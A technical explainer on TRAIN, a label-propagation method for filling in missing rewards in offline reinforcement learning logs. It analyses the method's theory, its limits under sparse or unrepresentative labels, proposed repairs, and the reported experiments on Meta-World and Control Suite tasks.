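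The method converges if every row of W_UU adds up to less than 1. In TRAIN this holds as long as there is at least one label, because the exponential is never exactly zero and so each unlabelled node puts some weight on each labelled one. The speed of convergence depends on how much weight goes to labelled nodes. If every node puts 90% of its weight on unlabelled nodes, each round can leave as much as 90% of the error, so getting it down to 1% can take about 44 rounds.

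The updates settle just as reliably if the labels are wrong or the distances are irrelevant to the reward. Reaching a fixed point therefore doesn't show that the error in the inferred rewards is within a certain range, although Qu and colleagues say it does.

### The rewards as the result of a random walk

The same solution also describes a random walk. A marker starts on U1 and moves at random, using U1's weights as probabilities. It goes to L1 with probability 0.6, L2 with probability 0.1 and U2 with probability 0.3. From U2 it moves again using U2's weights. The walk ends when the marker reaches a labelled node, and the inferred reward of the starting node is the average label of the nodes where such walks end.

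For U1 this is the probability of ending at L2, since L2's label is 1 and L1's is 0. The marker can get there directly, with probability 0.1, or through U2, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. It can also go to U2 and back, with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and then start afresh. The total is

0.25 × (1 + 0.12 + 0.12² + …) = 0.25/0.88 ≈ 0.284

as before. If the labels were 2 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, the same probabilities would give U1 a reward of 0.716 × 2 + 0.284 × 5 ≈ 2.85. The rounds of updating fit this picture too. After three rounds from zero, U1 has the value 0.262, which is the probability of reaching L2 in at most three steps.

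An inferred reward is an average of labels, so it always lies between the lowest and highest labels. Qu and colleagues claim otherwise in an appendix. They fix three labels at 1, 2 and 3, treat I − W_UU and W_UL as two numbers that vary independently between 0.01 and 0.09, and find that the inferred reward can exceed 3. But the two numbers can't vary independently, because each node's weights must add up to 1. If an unlabelled node puts equal weight on the three labels, 1 − W_UU must be three times W_UL, and the inferred reward is always 2.

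Training also differs from use in the number of steps. In training, f predicts a labelled reward directly from other labelled rewards, which takes one step. In use, if 10% of the pairs in a log have labels, scattered at random, a walk will take about ten steps on average to reach a labelled pair. Each extra step averages over more of the graph, so the inferred rewards will tend to be smoother than those f produced in training.

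### Label propagation before TRAIN

The updating rule is label propagation, a method for classification that predates TRAIN by about twenty years. Qu and colleagues trace it to Zhu and Ghahramani's *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation* (2002). In classification, the nodes might be scanned digits or documents, a few of which people have labelled.

*Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) describes the algorithm as a loop. Every node passes its label to its neighbours in proportion to the edge weights, the labelled nodes are reset to their original labels, and the process repeats until the labels stop changing. The reset is essential because the original labels would otherwise fade.

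The weights in this early version were exp(−d²/α²), where d is the distance between two nodes and α sets how far influence reaches, again divided so that each node's weights add up to 1. TRAIN's weights have the same form, with f in place of d²/α². The algorithm also needs little change to produce rewards instead of classes, because it already treats labels as real numbers, as Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006) point out in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*. A classifier with classes 0 and 1 would round 0.284 to 0, while TRAIN keeps it as a reward.

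*Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) derives the method from the principle that similar nodes should have similar values. It measures how badly a set of values violates this principle by taking the squared difference in value across each link, multiplying it by the similarity of the two nodes, and adding up the results. With the labelled nodes held fixed, this total is smallest exactly when the value of each unlabelled node is the weighted average of its neighbours' values.

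In the four-node example, with exp(−f) as the similarity and the link between the two labelled nodes left out, the total is 0.216 for TRAIN's solution of 0.284 for U1 and 0.614 for U2. Giving each unlabelled node the label of its nearest labelled node, 0 for U1 and 1 for U2, would raise the total to 0.475. TRAIN's solution is therefore the smoothest one that fits the labels under the learned similarity.

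Zhu and colleagues also gave the random-walk interpretation and an electrical one. In the electrical interpretation, each link is a resistor that conducts better the more similar the nodes it connects. Nodes labelled 1 are held at one volt and nodes labelled 0 at zero volts, and the voltage at each remaining node is its inferred value.

They were already learning the weights, with a separate length scale for each dimension of the data. They preferred length scales that pushed the values of unlabelled nodes close to 0 or 1. This makes sense for classes but not for rewards, where 0.5 may be the right answer. Also, as the length scales shrink to zero, each node takes the value of its nearest neighbour, so every unlabelled value becomes 0 or 1, whether or not it is correct. They pointed out this second problem and worked around it. TRAIN's criterion avoids both problems, because copying the reward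 of the nearest labelled pair still produces an error if the two rewards differ.

In *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003) assume that points are likely to have the same label if they are near each other or on the same structure, such as a cluster. TRAIN is based on this assumption, which Qu and colleagues repeat almost word for word, with rewards in place of labels.

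The second half of the assumption justifies passing labels through unlabelled nodes. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with two interlocking crescents of points, where only one point in each is labelled. Giving each point the nearest label gets some points wrong, because the tip of one crescent lies close to the middle of the other. Labels that spread from neighbour to neighbour follow the curve of each crescent to its end.

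In Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, a labelled node can change if its label differs from the values around it. At each round, every node takes a share α of its new value from its neighbours and the remaining 1 − α from its original value. Zhou and colleagues used α = 0.99 in their experiments. Unlabelled nodes have an original value of 0, which pulls them slightly towards 0. This pull matters little when choosing between classes but would bias a reward. Bengio and colleagues describe a version that also lets labelled nodes change but has almost none of this pull.

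TRAIN keeps its labels fixed, as Zhu and Ghahramani did, so a mistaken label stays and influences every unlabelled pair. Qu and colleagues took their labels from the simulator's true rewards, so there were no mistakes to correct. There would be more reason to use one of the versions that can revise labels if the labels came from annotators who get tired or change their standards.

### Similar pairs and successive pairs

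Qu and colleagues' introduction describes a different graph from the one in their formulas. In the introduction, each course of action forms a chain of state-action pairs, several chains join into a graph, and each link carries the probability of moving from one state to another. The formula for the weights uses only the distances between pairs, so shuffling the pairs would not change the weights between them.

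The two graphs would behave differently in the two-room world. An agent that follows the best policy goes from A to B and stays there, so a graph of transitions would have a strong link from (A, go) to (B, stay). Averaging rewards along that link would give (A, go) part of the reward of 1 that belongs to (B, stay). But under the Bellman equation, the value of "go" already includes the reward it leads to, so an offline algorithm trained on these inferred rewards would count some of that reward twice.

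In a graph based on distances, (A, go) and (B, stay) are as far apart as two pairs in this world can be, because they differ in both room and action. Using distances fits the definition of r(s, a) better, since the reward depends on the pair and not on what follows. In practice the two graphs will overlap more than this example suggests, because a robot's position barely changes from one camera frame to the next, so successive pairs in its log are usually similar.

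### Cutting the log into slices

Linking every pair to every other takes a lot of memory. Most of Qu and colleagues' datasets contain a million pairs, which means a trillion weights. At four bytes each, these would take about four terabytes, far more than any single graphics card can hold. Solving the equations exactly is an even bigger problem, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes when all nodes are linked, as Bengio and colleagues explain.

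Qu and colleagues therefore cut the log into consecutive slices and treat each slice as a separate graph. They report training time and memory use for five tasks at four slice sizes.

| Pairs per slice | Memory | Training time | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4 GB | 2.6–12.7 s | RTX 2070 Super, 8 GB |
| 20,000 | 5.9 GB | 13.1–14.8 s | RTX 2070 Super, 8 GB |
| 30,000 | 11.5–11.6 GB | 23.1–38.1 s | RTX 3090, 24 GB |
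| 40,000 | 19.6–19.7 GB | 28.3–40.1 s | RTX 3090, 24 GB |

The times in the upper and lower halves of the table are hard to compare because the hardware changed. If the times are per slice, a million pairs take at most about 20 minutes at either the smallest or the largest size, so computing time isn't much of an obstacle, and memory sets the limit.

Slicing removes the links between pairs in different slices, so a label in one slice can't influence a pair in another, however similar the two are. With slices of 10,000 pairs, the method keeps only 1% of the trillion weights, and with slices of 40,000 it keeps 4%. Qu and colleagues argue that cutting the log in order loses little, because their data come from learning algorithms that improved over time, and similar behaviour tends to occur at about the same stage of training. This is plausible for such data, but less so for a log that pools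 many robots or hospitals, where the best match for a pair could be anywhere in the log.

Slicing also makes the location of the labels matter. Qu and colleagues chose 10–20% of the pairs at random to be labelled, depending on the task, so a slice of 10,000 pairs contains at least about 1,000 labels. A human annotator is more likely to score whole episodes. If she labelled 250 consecutive episodes of 400 steps each, she would also cover 10% of a million pairs, but her labels would fill about ten slices and leave the other ninety with none.

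The method fails in a slice without labels. Each node's weight is all on other unlabelled nodes, so the matrix I − W_UU has no inverse, and updating from zero leaves every reward at zero. Bengio and colleagues add a small term that pulls values towards 0, partly to handle such cases, but the resulting answer may not be useful. It is better to spread the labels over the slices, or to avoid slicing by linking each pair only to its closest neighbours. With ten neighbours each, a million pairs need about ten million links, although finding the neighbours also takes computation.

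### Training a policy on the completed log

Once every pair has a reward, Qu and colleagues train a policy on the whole log, using both the known and inferred rewards. They use critic-regularised regression (CRR), though any offline algorithm would work. CRR estimates Q(s, a) from the rewards, then trains a policy to imitate the actions in the log, favouring those with a high estimated advantage.

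CRR treats an inferred reward like a true one. In the four-node example, it would treat U1's 0.284 as just as certain as L1's 0, although the first is an average over possible walks and the second is a measurement. A node's reward is less certain when its walks end at very different labels than when they all end at similar ones. The random walk could therefore supply a measure of uncertainty, but TRAIN passes on only the average.

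## When the inferred rewards can be right

TRAIN gives every pair a reward if its slice contains at least one label. These rewards can be close to the true ones only if similar pairs have similar rewards and the distance between pairs reflects the differences that matter. The log must also contain labels near every region where the reward changes, and the labelled pairs must be representative of the unlabelled ones.

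### Similar pairs, similar rewards

Many ordinary tasks break the smoothness assumption because their reward jumps. Suppose a gripper moves along a line from position 0 to a handle at position 1, earning a reward of 1 only when it touches the handle. Only the two ends are labelled, with rewards of 0 and 1. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, worked out the result for a large log with short links. If the pairs are evenly spaced, the inferred reward rises in a straight line between the labels. At position 0.8 the gripper gets a reward of 0.8, although it hasn't touched the handle.

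If the density of pairs varies, the slope of the inferred reward at each point is proportional to 1/p², where p is the density there. Suppose the log has only a tenth as many pairs per centimetre between 0.85 and 0.95 as elsewhere. That stretch then accounts for 92% of the rise, and the inferred reward at 0.8 falls to 0.07. This follows from the cluster half of the assumption, and it helps when the true reward changes where the data are thin. But a careful robot slows down as it approaches a handle, so its log is densest just before contact, and the inferred reward rises mostly further back, where the robot was moving fast.

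More labels limit the errors. In this example, only the pairs between the last label before the jump and the first label after it get a wrong reward.

Clusters can also form for reasons unrelated to the reward. In a log from two hospitals, the most obvious clusters may reflect the hospitals' equipment, while the reward depends on how patients recover. *Fundamental Limitations of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Lu, 2009) gives examples in which a learner that relies on the cluster assumption does much worse than one that ignores the unlabelled data, even in favourable conditions.

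### A distance that tracks the reward

In early experiments, Zhu and colleagues spread labels over 2,200 scanned images of the digits 1 and 2, measuring similarity pixel by pixel. Nearly all the inferred values came out close to 1, so the method classified most of the images as the digit 1. Zhu and colleagues blamed the pixel distance and warned against fully trusting the graph. The order of the values was still useful, and accuracy improved a lot once they rescaled the values to match each digit's share of the data, which they estimated from the labelled images. A similar correction for rewards could use the average label, but the average label is a good estimate of the average reward over the log only if the labelled pairs are representative.

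TRAIN uses the labelled pairs to learn how to measure distance, so it can learn to ignore a robot's arm position if only speed matters. But it can't learn how much a feature matters if that feature never varies among those pairs. If the floor was dry in every labelled pair, the distance in wetness between any two pairs is zero, so changing the weight on wetness doesn't affect the training error. Gradient descent then leaves that weight where it started, even if walking fast on a wet floor is dangerous.

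### No reward outside the range of the labels

The inferred rewards are R_U = P R_L, where P = (I − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL. Each row of P contains the multipliers that one unlabelled pair applies to the known rewards. The random walk suggests that these multipliers are probabilities, and a short matrix proof shows that every inferred reward is a weighted average of the known rewards.

No entry of P can be negative, because

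(I − W_UU)⁻¹ = I + W_UU + W_UU² + …

and neither the terms of this series nor W_UL contain negative numbers. The rows of P also add up to 1. To see this, write **1** for a list of ones of whatever length fits. Each unlabelled pair's weights add up to 1, so

W_UU **1** + W_UL **1** = **1**, and therefore W_UL **1** = (I − W_UU) **1**

Multiplying both sides by (I − W_UU)⁻¹ gives P **1** = **1**.

In the four-node example, the rows of P are (0.716, 0.284) for U1 and (0.386, 0.614) for U2. The equation above also shows why I − W_UU and W_UL can't vary independently, although they do in the appendix by Qu and colleagues.

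Suppose U1 is a moment when the robot crushes someone's hand, and its true reward is −10. The labels are 0 and 1, so TRAIN will infer a reward between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are. A better distance function can't fix this. No pair can get a higher reward than the best label either, so an unusually good action looks at most as good as the best labelled one.

A label for one disaster only partly helps in inferring the rewards of others. If L1's label and U1's true reward were both −10, U1's inferred reward would be 0.716 × (−10) + 0.284 × 1 ≈ −6.9, because the average always includes some of the better labels.

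Slicing makes the problem worse because the bound applies to each slice separately. Suppose a log of a million pairs contains 20 damaging collisions, each lasting one step and each in a different slice. If a random 10% of the pairs are labelled, about two of the collisions will have labels. The rest are in slices with no labelled collision, so their inferred rewards will be too high. An annotator who suspects this could add a labelled collision to every slice, perhaps from a simulator.

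### Convergence

The series in the proof has a finite sum only if every walk eventually reaches a label. TRAIN meets this condition because each row of W_UU sums to less than 1. If a graph links each pair only to its nearest neighbours, many rows can sum to exactly 1. The updates still converge if a chain of links leads from every unlabelled pair to a label.

It can be hard to tell when the updates have converged. In one of Nadler and colleagues' simulations, the updates had not converged after 1,000 rounds, although the remaining discrepancies in the equations were only about 0.0002. When nearly all the weight is on unlabelled nodes, each round closes only a tiny part of the gap between the current values and their limit, so a small change between rounds doesn't mean the limit is near.

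Reaching the limit isn't evidence of accuracy either, because the updates converge just as fast when the labels are wrong.

### Labels that don't represent the log

Qu and colleagues drew their labelled pairs at random, so the labels covered common situations in proportion to how often they occurred. People who label by hand often choose what to label, and may prefer clear successes or skip footage too dark to judge.

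If the annotator skips a whole region, the pairs in it get their rewards from labelled pairs outside it. Suppose the log has a hundred unlabelled pairs from a dark corridor, and each puts 99% of its weight on the others. A random walk that starts at one of them takes about a hundred steps to leave the group. By then its starting point hardly matters, so all hundred pairs get nearly the same reward, whatever the robot did in the corridor.

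Hiding some labelled rewards and predicting them from the rest, as TRAIN does in training, won't reveal this. The test covers only the kinds of pairs the annotator chose, and the error on those pairs can be small even when the rewards in the corridor are arbitrary.

### Too many unlabelled pairs

A similar loss of information can affect the whole log. Nadler and colleagues studied what happens when the number of labels stays fixed and the number of unlabelled points grows without limit. If the data have two or more dimensions, the inferred values approach a constant everywhere except in narrow spikes at the labelled points.

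The method looks for the smoothest values that fit the labels, but in two or more dimensions it can fit them with ever narrower spikes at almost no penalty. In the limit, the penalty for roughness is the squared slope, added up over the whole region. A spike of radius ε has a slope of about 1/ε over a volume proportional to ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions, so its penalty is proportional to ε^(d−2). In three dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the squared slope by four but divides the volume by eight, so the penalty falls by half. In two dimensions the penalty can also be made almost zero, but the spike must be shaped more carefully. In one dimension a narrower spike has a larger penalty, which is why the gripper example gave reasonable values.

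The random walk leads to the same conclusion. When labels are very rare, a walk passes through the whole graph before it reaches a labelled pair, so where it ends no longer depends on where it began. Every unlabelled pair then gets roughly the same average of the labels, which can differ from the average over the log. If an annotator labelled 80 successes and 20 failures, each unlabelled pair would get about 0.8 even if only 5% of the log consisted of successes. This assumes that the labelled pairs have similar total link strength, which also affects the average.

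Flat values do less harm in classification, where a well-placed threshold can still separate the classes. Nadler and colleagues ran a 20-dimensional simulation with one label per class, choosing the best link length for each amount of unlabelled data. As they added unlabelled points, the classification error at the best threshold fell slightly, but the squared error, which matters more for rewards, approached 1. Predicting 0 everywhere gives the same squared error when the true values are −1 and 1. Inferring rewards is a regression task because it involves predicting numbers, and Nadler and colleagues describe such flat predictions as inappropriate for regression.

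### Are 10–20% of labels enough?

Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, worked out when flattening occurs. They considered points scattered at random in a d-dimensional region, with links between points within a distance of about ε. A random share β of the points in part of the region have labels. As the number of points grows, the method gives sensible values if β is much larger than ε² and flattens them if β is much smaller.

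The square comes from the random walk. A walk takes about 1/β steps to reach a label, but because the steps go in random directions, it ends only about ε/√β from where it started. With 10% of the points labelled, the walk takes about ten steps and ends about three link lengths away, so the inferred reward is a local average. With 0.1% labelled, it takes about a thousand steps and ends about 32 link lengths away, a distance that may span the whole region.

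Short links therefore help, but they must be long enough to reach the nearest neighbours. In a region of size 1 with n points, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart. Substituting this for ε shows that the number of labels must be well above n^(1−2/d). This is a rough guide because it leaves out constants and logarithms, and because Calder and colleagues have proved their result only for longer links, though they expect it to hold for links nearly this short.

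| Dimensions | Threshold for a slice of 10,000 pairs | Threshold for a log of 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 labels | 100 labels |
| 6 | 460 labels | 10,000 labels |
| 10 | 1,600 labels | 63,000 labels |
| *Labels at 10%* | *1,000* | *100,000* |

When 10–20% of the pairs are labelled, the inferred rewards are unlikely to flatten if the data have only a few dimensions. With ten dimensions, a slice of 10,000 pairs may have too few labels to prevent it. Dimensions here are the independent ways the data vary. A humanoid robot's state contains more than ten measurements, but many of them vary together, so the data have fewer dimensions than measurements. Nadler and colleagues note that the number of dimensions is usually unknown.

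The inferred rewards also depend on the learned distance. If f barely increases with distance, a walk can jump anywhere in a single step, and every pair gets close to the average label even when half the log has labels. Training discourages such an f because it predicts the labelled rewards badly. But training uses only the labelled pairs, so the training error doesn't reflect flattening caused by the unlabelled ones. If a log with 100,000 labels grows from one million pairs to ten million, the share of labels falls from 10% to 1% and a typical walk lengthens from ten steps to a hundred, but the training error stays the same. A better test would be to hide some labels, run the full updates on the whole log, and compare the results with the hidden labels.

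TRAIN's labels came from a simulator, so no one had to score pairs by hand. Someone who hand-scores 1,000 pairs from a log of a million labels 0.1% of it, well within the range where flattening is a danger. In Calder and colleagues' simulation of 100,000 points in a square, spikes appear at the labelled points even when 1% are labelled.

### Repairs for sparse labels

Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) developed the best-known repair, a classification method, in *Poisson Learning*. They first tested ordinary label propagation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With one label per digit, it classified only about 16% of the images correctly. Subtracting the flat value from the results before choosing a digit raised accuracy to 85.9%, so the slight differences between the nearly constant values still contained most of the information.

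Poisson learning starts random walks from the labelled nodes. Each walker carries its starting node's label minus the average label, and each node sums the values carried by the walkers that visit it. Early on, the walkers are near their starting points, so the sum reflects which labels are close. Later, they are spread over the whole graph, and their contributions cancel because the differences from the average sum to zero. If some classes are overrepresented among the labels, a further step multiplies each class's score by its true share of the data divided by its share of the labels. If successes made up 80% of the labels but 5% of the log, their scores would be multiplied by 0.0625.

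This works for choosing a class, but the scores aren't rewards. They average zero, and their scale has no fixed relation to the original labels. Someone would have to convert them, for example by fitting a line to labels held back from the graph.

Reweighting the graph suits rewards better because it keeps the labels as values. A simple version multiplies the strength of links to labelled points by the ratio of unlabelled to labelled points, but the inferred values still flatten when labels are very rare. *Properly-weighted graph Laplacian for semi-supervised learning* (2018) strengthens the links throughout the area around each label, and proves that the inferred values then approach the labels smoothly, however much unlabelled data there is.

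Another repair raises the differences across links to a power p higher than 2. The penalty for a spike is then proportional to ε^(d−p), so if p is larger than d, narrower spikes get larger penalties. *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (2016) finds that solutions degenerate whenever p is d or less, and suggests p = d + 1. The drawback of much higher powers is that the result depends less and less on where the unlabelled data lie. Choosing p also requires knowing d.

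All of these repairs for numerical labels keep the inferred rewards within the range of the labels. Nadler and colleagues suggest another repair, the iterated Laplacian, which penalises curvature as well as slope and can give rewards outside that range. For example, if three nodes are in a row and only the first two are labelled, with 0 and 1, the ordinary method gives the third node a 1, like its only neighbour. The iterated version for three-dimensional data gives it 1.5, because it partly continues the upward trend. The iterated method can therefore infer that something is worse than anything the annotator scored, but it can also continue a trend where the true reward levels off. *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning on Hypergraphs* (2025) develops a related method that applies such penalties at several scales, and reports that it helps on standard classification tests.

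All of these methods give scarce labels more influence, including labels that are wrong. *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances* (2025) reports no known earlier method designed specifically to withstand corrupted labels. Zhu and colleagues had suggested attaching an extra node to any pair with a doubtful label and putting the label on that node, so that the pair itself can take a different value.

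### Measuring ignorance

TRAIN's weights don't show how isolated a pair is, because each pair's weights must add up to 1. If U1's similarities to the other three nodes were a thousand times smaller, dividing them by their sum would still give weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and U1 would still get a reward of 0.35.

Zhu and colleagues' original model contains a measure that would reveal this. They treat the unknown values as random, with smoother sets of values more probable, which makes the model a Gaussian field. Its average is the usual graph solution. Its variances are proportional to the diagonal entries of (D − S)⁻¹, where S contains the raw similarities exp(−f) between unlabelled nodes and D contains each node's total similarity to all the others. For the four-node example,

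D − S = [1, −0.3; −0.3, 0.75]

and the variances are 1.14 for U1 and 1.52 for U2, in units that depend on the overall scale of the rewards. If U1's similarities shrink by a factor of a thousand, its variance rises to about 1,000.

However, the variance depends only on the graph, not the labels, so it is 1.14 whether U1's true reward is 0.3 or −10. It can reveal missing evidence but not a failure of the smoothness assumption. The spread of the labels where the walks end doesn't reveal the failure either when the true reward is −10, since both labels are far from that value.

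A Gaussian process is a similar model that covers every possible pair, including pairs outside the log. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, use one as a starting assumption about rewards when the data are demonstrations. For reward labels, suppose the model starts with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, and receives one label that is exactly right. If another pair's reward has a correlation of c with the labelled pair's reward, its estimate is c times the label, with a variance of 1 − c². With c = 0.9, a label of 1 leads to an estimate of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19. With c = 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99, so the model has learned almost nothing about that pair.

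These variances also depend on the chosen model. A Bayesian version of a graph method can still behave badly as unlabelled data accumulate. *Large Data and Zero Noise Limits of Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Dunlop, Slepčev and colleagues, 2018) derives conditions on the roughness penalty that give the Bayesian version a well-defined limit.

### Choosing what to label next

An annotator who has time for a few more labels can also use the variances to choose which nodes to label. In the four-node example, labelling U1 would leave U2 with a variance of 1.33, while labelling U2 would leave U1 with a variance of 1, so it is better to label U2. The annotator can work this out before knowing the new label, because the variances don't depend on its value.

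Labelling the most uncertain pair can waste effort. An isolated pair has a huge variance, but its label has almost no influence on other pairs, so it is better to label the pair that would most reduce the total uncertainty across the log. *Topology-Aware Active Learning on Graphs* (2025) belongs to a line of research on using the graph's structure to make this choice.

Variance also doesn't measure how important a pair is. A moment that might be a serious accident deserves a label even if the graph model is confident about it, because leaving a disaster unlabelled limits how low the inferred rewards of similar pairs can be. Pairs chosen for their uncertainty or importance aren't a random sample, so to measure the accuracy of the inferred rewards over the whole log, an annotator should also label some randomly chosen pairs and keep them out of the graph.

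### Pairs outside the log

Transductive inference gives rewards only to the pairs in the log. If the log shows a car only braking at a junction, TRAIN gives no reward to accelerating there, however many times the car passed that junction. So an engineer can't use the inferred rewards to monitor a robot in a new building, or to score an action that a planner is considering.

One could extend the method to a new pair by giving it the weighted average of all the rewards already in the graph. For example, a pair with half its weight on U1 and half on L2 would get (0.284 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.64. The result would still lie within the range of the labels, so even a pair unlike anything in the log would get an ordinary-looking reward. A Gaussian process would also give an estimate for such a pair, but with a variance close to the prior variance.

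## What the experiments show

Qu and colleagues tested TRAIN in conditions that suit it, with many error-free labels spread at random. They measured how much true reward a policy earned after training on the completed log. A high score shows that the inferred rewards were good enough for that learner and log, but not that they were correct, because offline algorithms sometimes learn good policies from rewards that are plainly wrong.

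### Tasks, logs and labels

The tests covered 41 tasks from Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects, and five from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies run, walk, swim or swing up a pole. For each Meta-World task, Qu and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, and logged everything it did. For the other five, they used public logs.

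The labels were the simulator's true rewards. Even the smallest share, 10% of a million pairs, is 100,000 labels, which would take a person about 139 hours at five seconds each. Qu and colleagues say that 10–15% is enough for most tasks and that a few complex ones need 20%, so they may have chosen each task's share based on how many labels TRAIN needed. They report policy scores at only one share per task.

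The experiments compared TRAIN with behaviour cloning and two other ways of filling in rewards. One, time-guided rewards, trains a reward model on annotated timesteps and treats the unlabelled data as having zero reward. The other, from Yu and colleagues, sets the missing rewards to zero, and in these experiments it also reweights the unlabelled pairs. TRAIN and the other two reward methods all used critic-regularised regression (CRR) to learn the policy. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

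### Where TRAIN wins

Each step in Meta-World gives a reward of at most 10, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the highest possible return is 5,000. These are some of the average returns.

| Task | Cloning | Time-guided rewards | Zeros | TRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stick-pull | 592 | 442 | 408 | 4,128 |
| hand-insert | 56 | 443 | 409 | 4,016 |
| door-open | 1,082 | 3,985 | 1,949 | 4,451 |
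| push-back | 9 | 137 | 79 | 201 |
| door-close | 3,862 | 4,328 | 4,451 | 4,512 |
| reach | 3,209 | 4,761 | 4,581 | 4,668 |
| button-press | 1,911 | 3,301 | 3,508 | 3,435 |

TRAIN had the highest average on 36 of the 41 tasks. It scored at least twice as high as zero-filling on 11 tasks, but the two were within 10% of each other on 20. The 61-point gap on door-close is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds for either method. Zero-filling scored higher on three tasks, by at most 84 points. On push-back, TRAIN scored higher than the other methods but reached only 4% of the maximum.

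The easy tasks are a weak test of the rewards' quality. Cloning, which ignores rewards, scored above 4,000 on six tasks, so those logs must have contained a lot of competent behaviour. Stick-pull is a more informative test. The two rival methods used the same log and learner as TRAIN but scored about a tenth as much, so TRAIN's rewards must have contained useful information that theirs lacked. Both rivals also did worse than cloning on that task, which suggests that learning from badly inferred rewards can work less well than ignoring rewards.

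TRAIN also ended with the best results on the five Control Suite tasks, though on the running humanoid it performed about as well as the two other methods that fill in rewards for much of training. Cloning barely worked for the swimming fish or the running cheetah. Qu and colleagues also ran nine tasks using camera images instead of joint measurements and report that TRAIN still performed well.

### The importance of the distance

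Qu and colleagues tested whether splitting states and actions into parts helps. They repeated nine tasks with only the states split, only the actions split, or neither split.

| Task | Both split | States only | Actions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 4,532 | 3,158 | 2,185 | 1,034 |
| Sweep-into | 2,257 | 1,971 | 1,734 | 665 |
| Button-press | 3,435 | 3,145 | 2,576 | 1,089 |
| Drawer-open | 4,466 | 2,998 | 2,514 | 1,727 |
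| Humanoid run | 359 | 201 | 154 | 26 |

Without any splitting, TRAIN scored below both cloning and zero-filling on all four Meta-World tasks in this table. On hammer, for instance, it scored below cloning's 2,205 and zero-filling's 2,692. TRAIN's advantage therefore required both spreading rewards along links and a distance that could weight parts of the state differently.

Someone has to choose how to divide the state into parts. This is easy for the humanoid, whose state comes already divided, but a hospital record may have no obvious division. None of the tests measures how much a poor choice would worsen the results.

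### Errors in the rewards themselves

Qu and colleagues also measured the mean squared error between TRAIN's inferred rewards and the true ones on nine tasks. The error fell as the share of labelled pairs rose, and it tended to be larger on tasks with higher-dimensional states and actions. This agrees with the theory of label propagation, in which more dimensions require more labels. Changing the formula for the distance within each part made little difference.

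Measuring the error in the inferred rewards tests reward inference more directly than scoring a policy does. However, the error is reported only for TRAIN, so we don't know whether its rewards were closer to the truth than those of the other methods on the tasks where it outperformed them.

The mean squared error can also be low when the most important rewards are wrong. If a log of a million pairs contains 20 collisions, and the inferred reward for each is too high by 10, these errors add only 20 × 10²/1,000,000 = 0.002 to the mean squared error. The mean also gives pairs from clumsy early attempts the same weight as pairs on the best route, where accurate rewards matter more.

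### Other ways to fill in missing rewards

Konyushkova and colleagues developed time-guided rewards for logs where an annotator has labelled the timesteps of some demonstrations. The reward model learns from these labels and from artificial zero rewards assigned to the unlabelled data, which stop it from giving high rewards to everything. On a simulated robot arm, the same learner performed nearly as well with rewards from their semi-supervised methods as with true rewards. They noted that a reward model needn't be perfect to produce a useful policy.

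Qu and colleagues argue that time-guided rewards do well on simple movements such as reach because the zeros make the annotated path stand out. When a task can be completed in many ways, the same zeros penalise good routes that weren't annotated. The tests may also have put the method at a disadvantage, since it was designed for annotated demonstrations but the labels were scattered at random.

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna et al., 2020) introduced ORIL, a method that needs no scores. ORIL trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the rest of the log, uses the classifier's output as a reward, and runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the whole log. It outperformed behavioural cloning on a range of simulated control and manipulation tasks.

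A simple classifier would score good behaviour in the unlabelled part too low. Suppose the log contains 100 demonstrations and 900 other runs, of which 100 are just as good. Half the examples of a moment typical of success then come from the other runs, so the classifier gives it 0.5 instead of 1. ORIL reduces this problem with a training objective that assumes some of the unlabelled runs are good. Its output still measures resemblance to the demonstrator, so it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

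Writing zeros is the crudest method, but Yu and colleagues showed that it has a sound basis when the labelled pairs are a random sample. Let f(s, a) be the share of a pair's occurrences that have labels. After the missing rewards are replaced with zeros, the pair's average reward is

f(s, a) × r(s, a)

If f is 0.1 everywhere, every average reward is a tenth of its true value, and the best policy stays the same. If an annotator labels some regions more than others, f varies and the best policy can change.

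The labelled pairs in TRAIN's tests were chosen at random, so this kind of bias probably doesn't explain why zero-filling did so badly on stick-pull. Noise is a more likely reason. For example, if two actions have true rewards of 8 and 4, and 10% of their occurrences are labelled, their average filled-in rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, but the individual values are mostly zeros with an occasional 8 or 4. The learner needs about 180 examples of each action before the difference between the averages is twice its standard error. With complete labels, one example of each would be enough. In a continuous task, exact pairs rarely recur, so the learner also has to average over similar pairs. TRAIN's graph does this averaging before training starts.

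Adding unlabelled data can help even when labelling it with zero reward biases the rewards. Yu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the learned policy's performance that includes both the bias from wrong rewards and the error from having too little data. The bias grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The error from scarce data grows with the square of the horizon, so in long tasks the benefit of more data is more likely to outweigh the harm from wrong rewards.

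In experiments on four Meta-World tasks, labelling the unlabelled data with zero reward worked better than labelling it with learned rewards. The tasks were opening and closing doors and drawers, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The unlabelled data for each task came from the other tasks.

| Training data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 33% |
| All data, rewards from a learned predictor | 41% |
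| All data, zeros for missing rewards | 56% |
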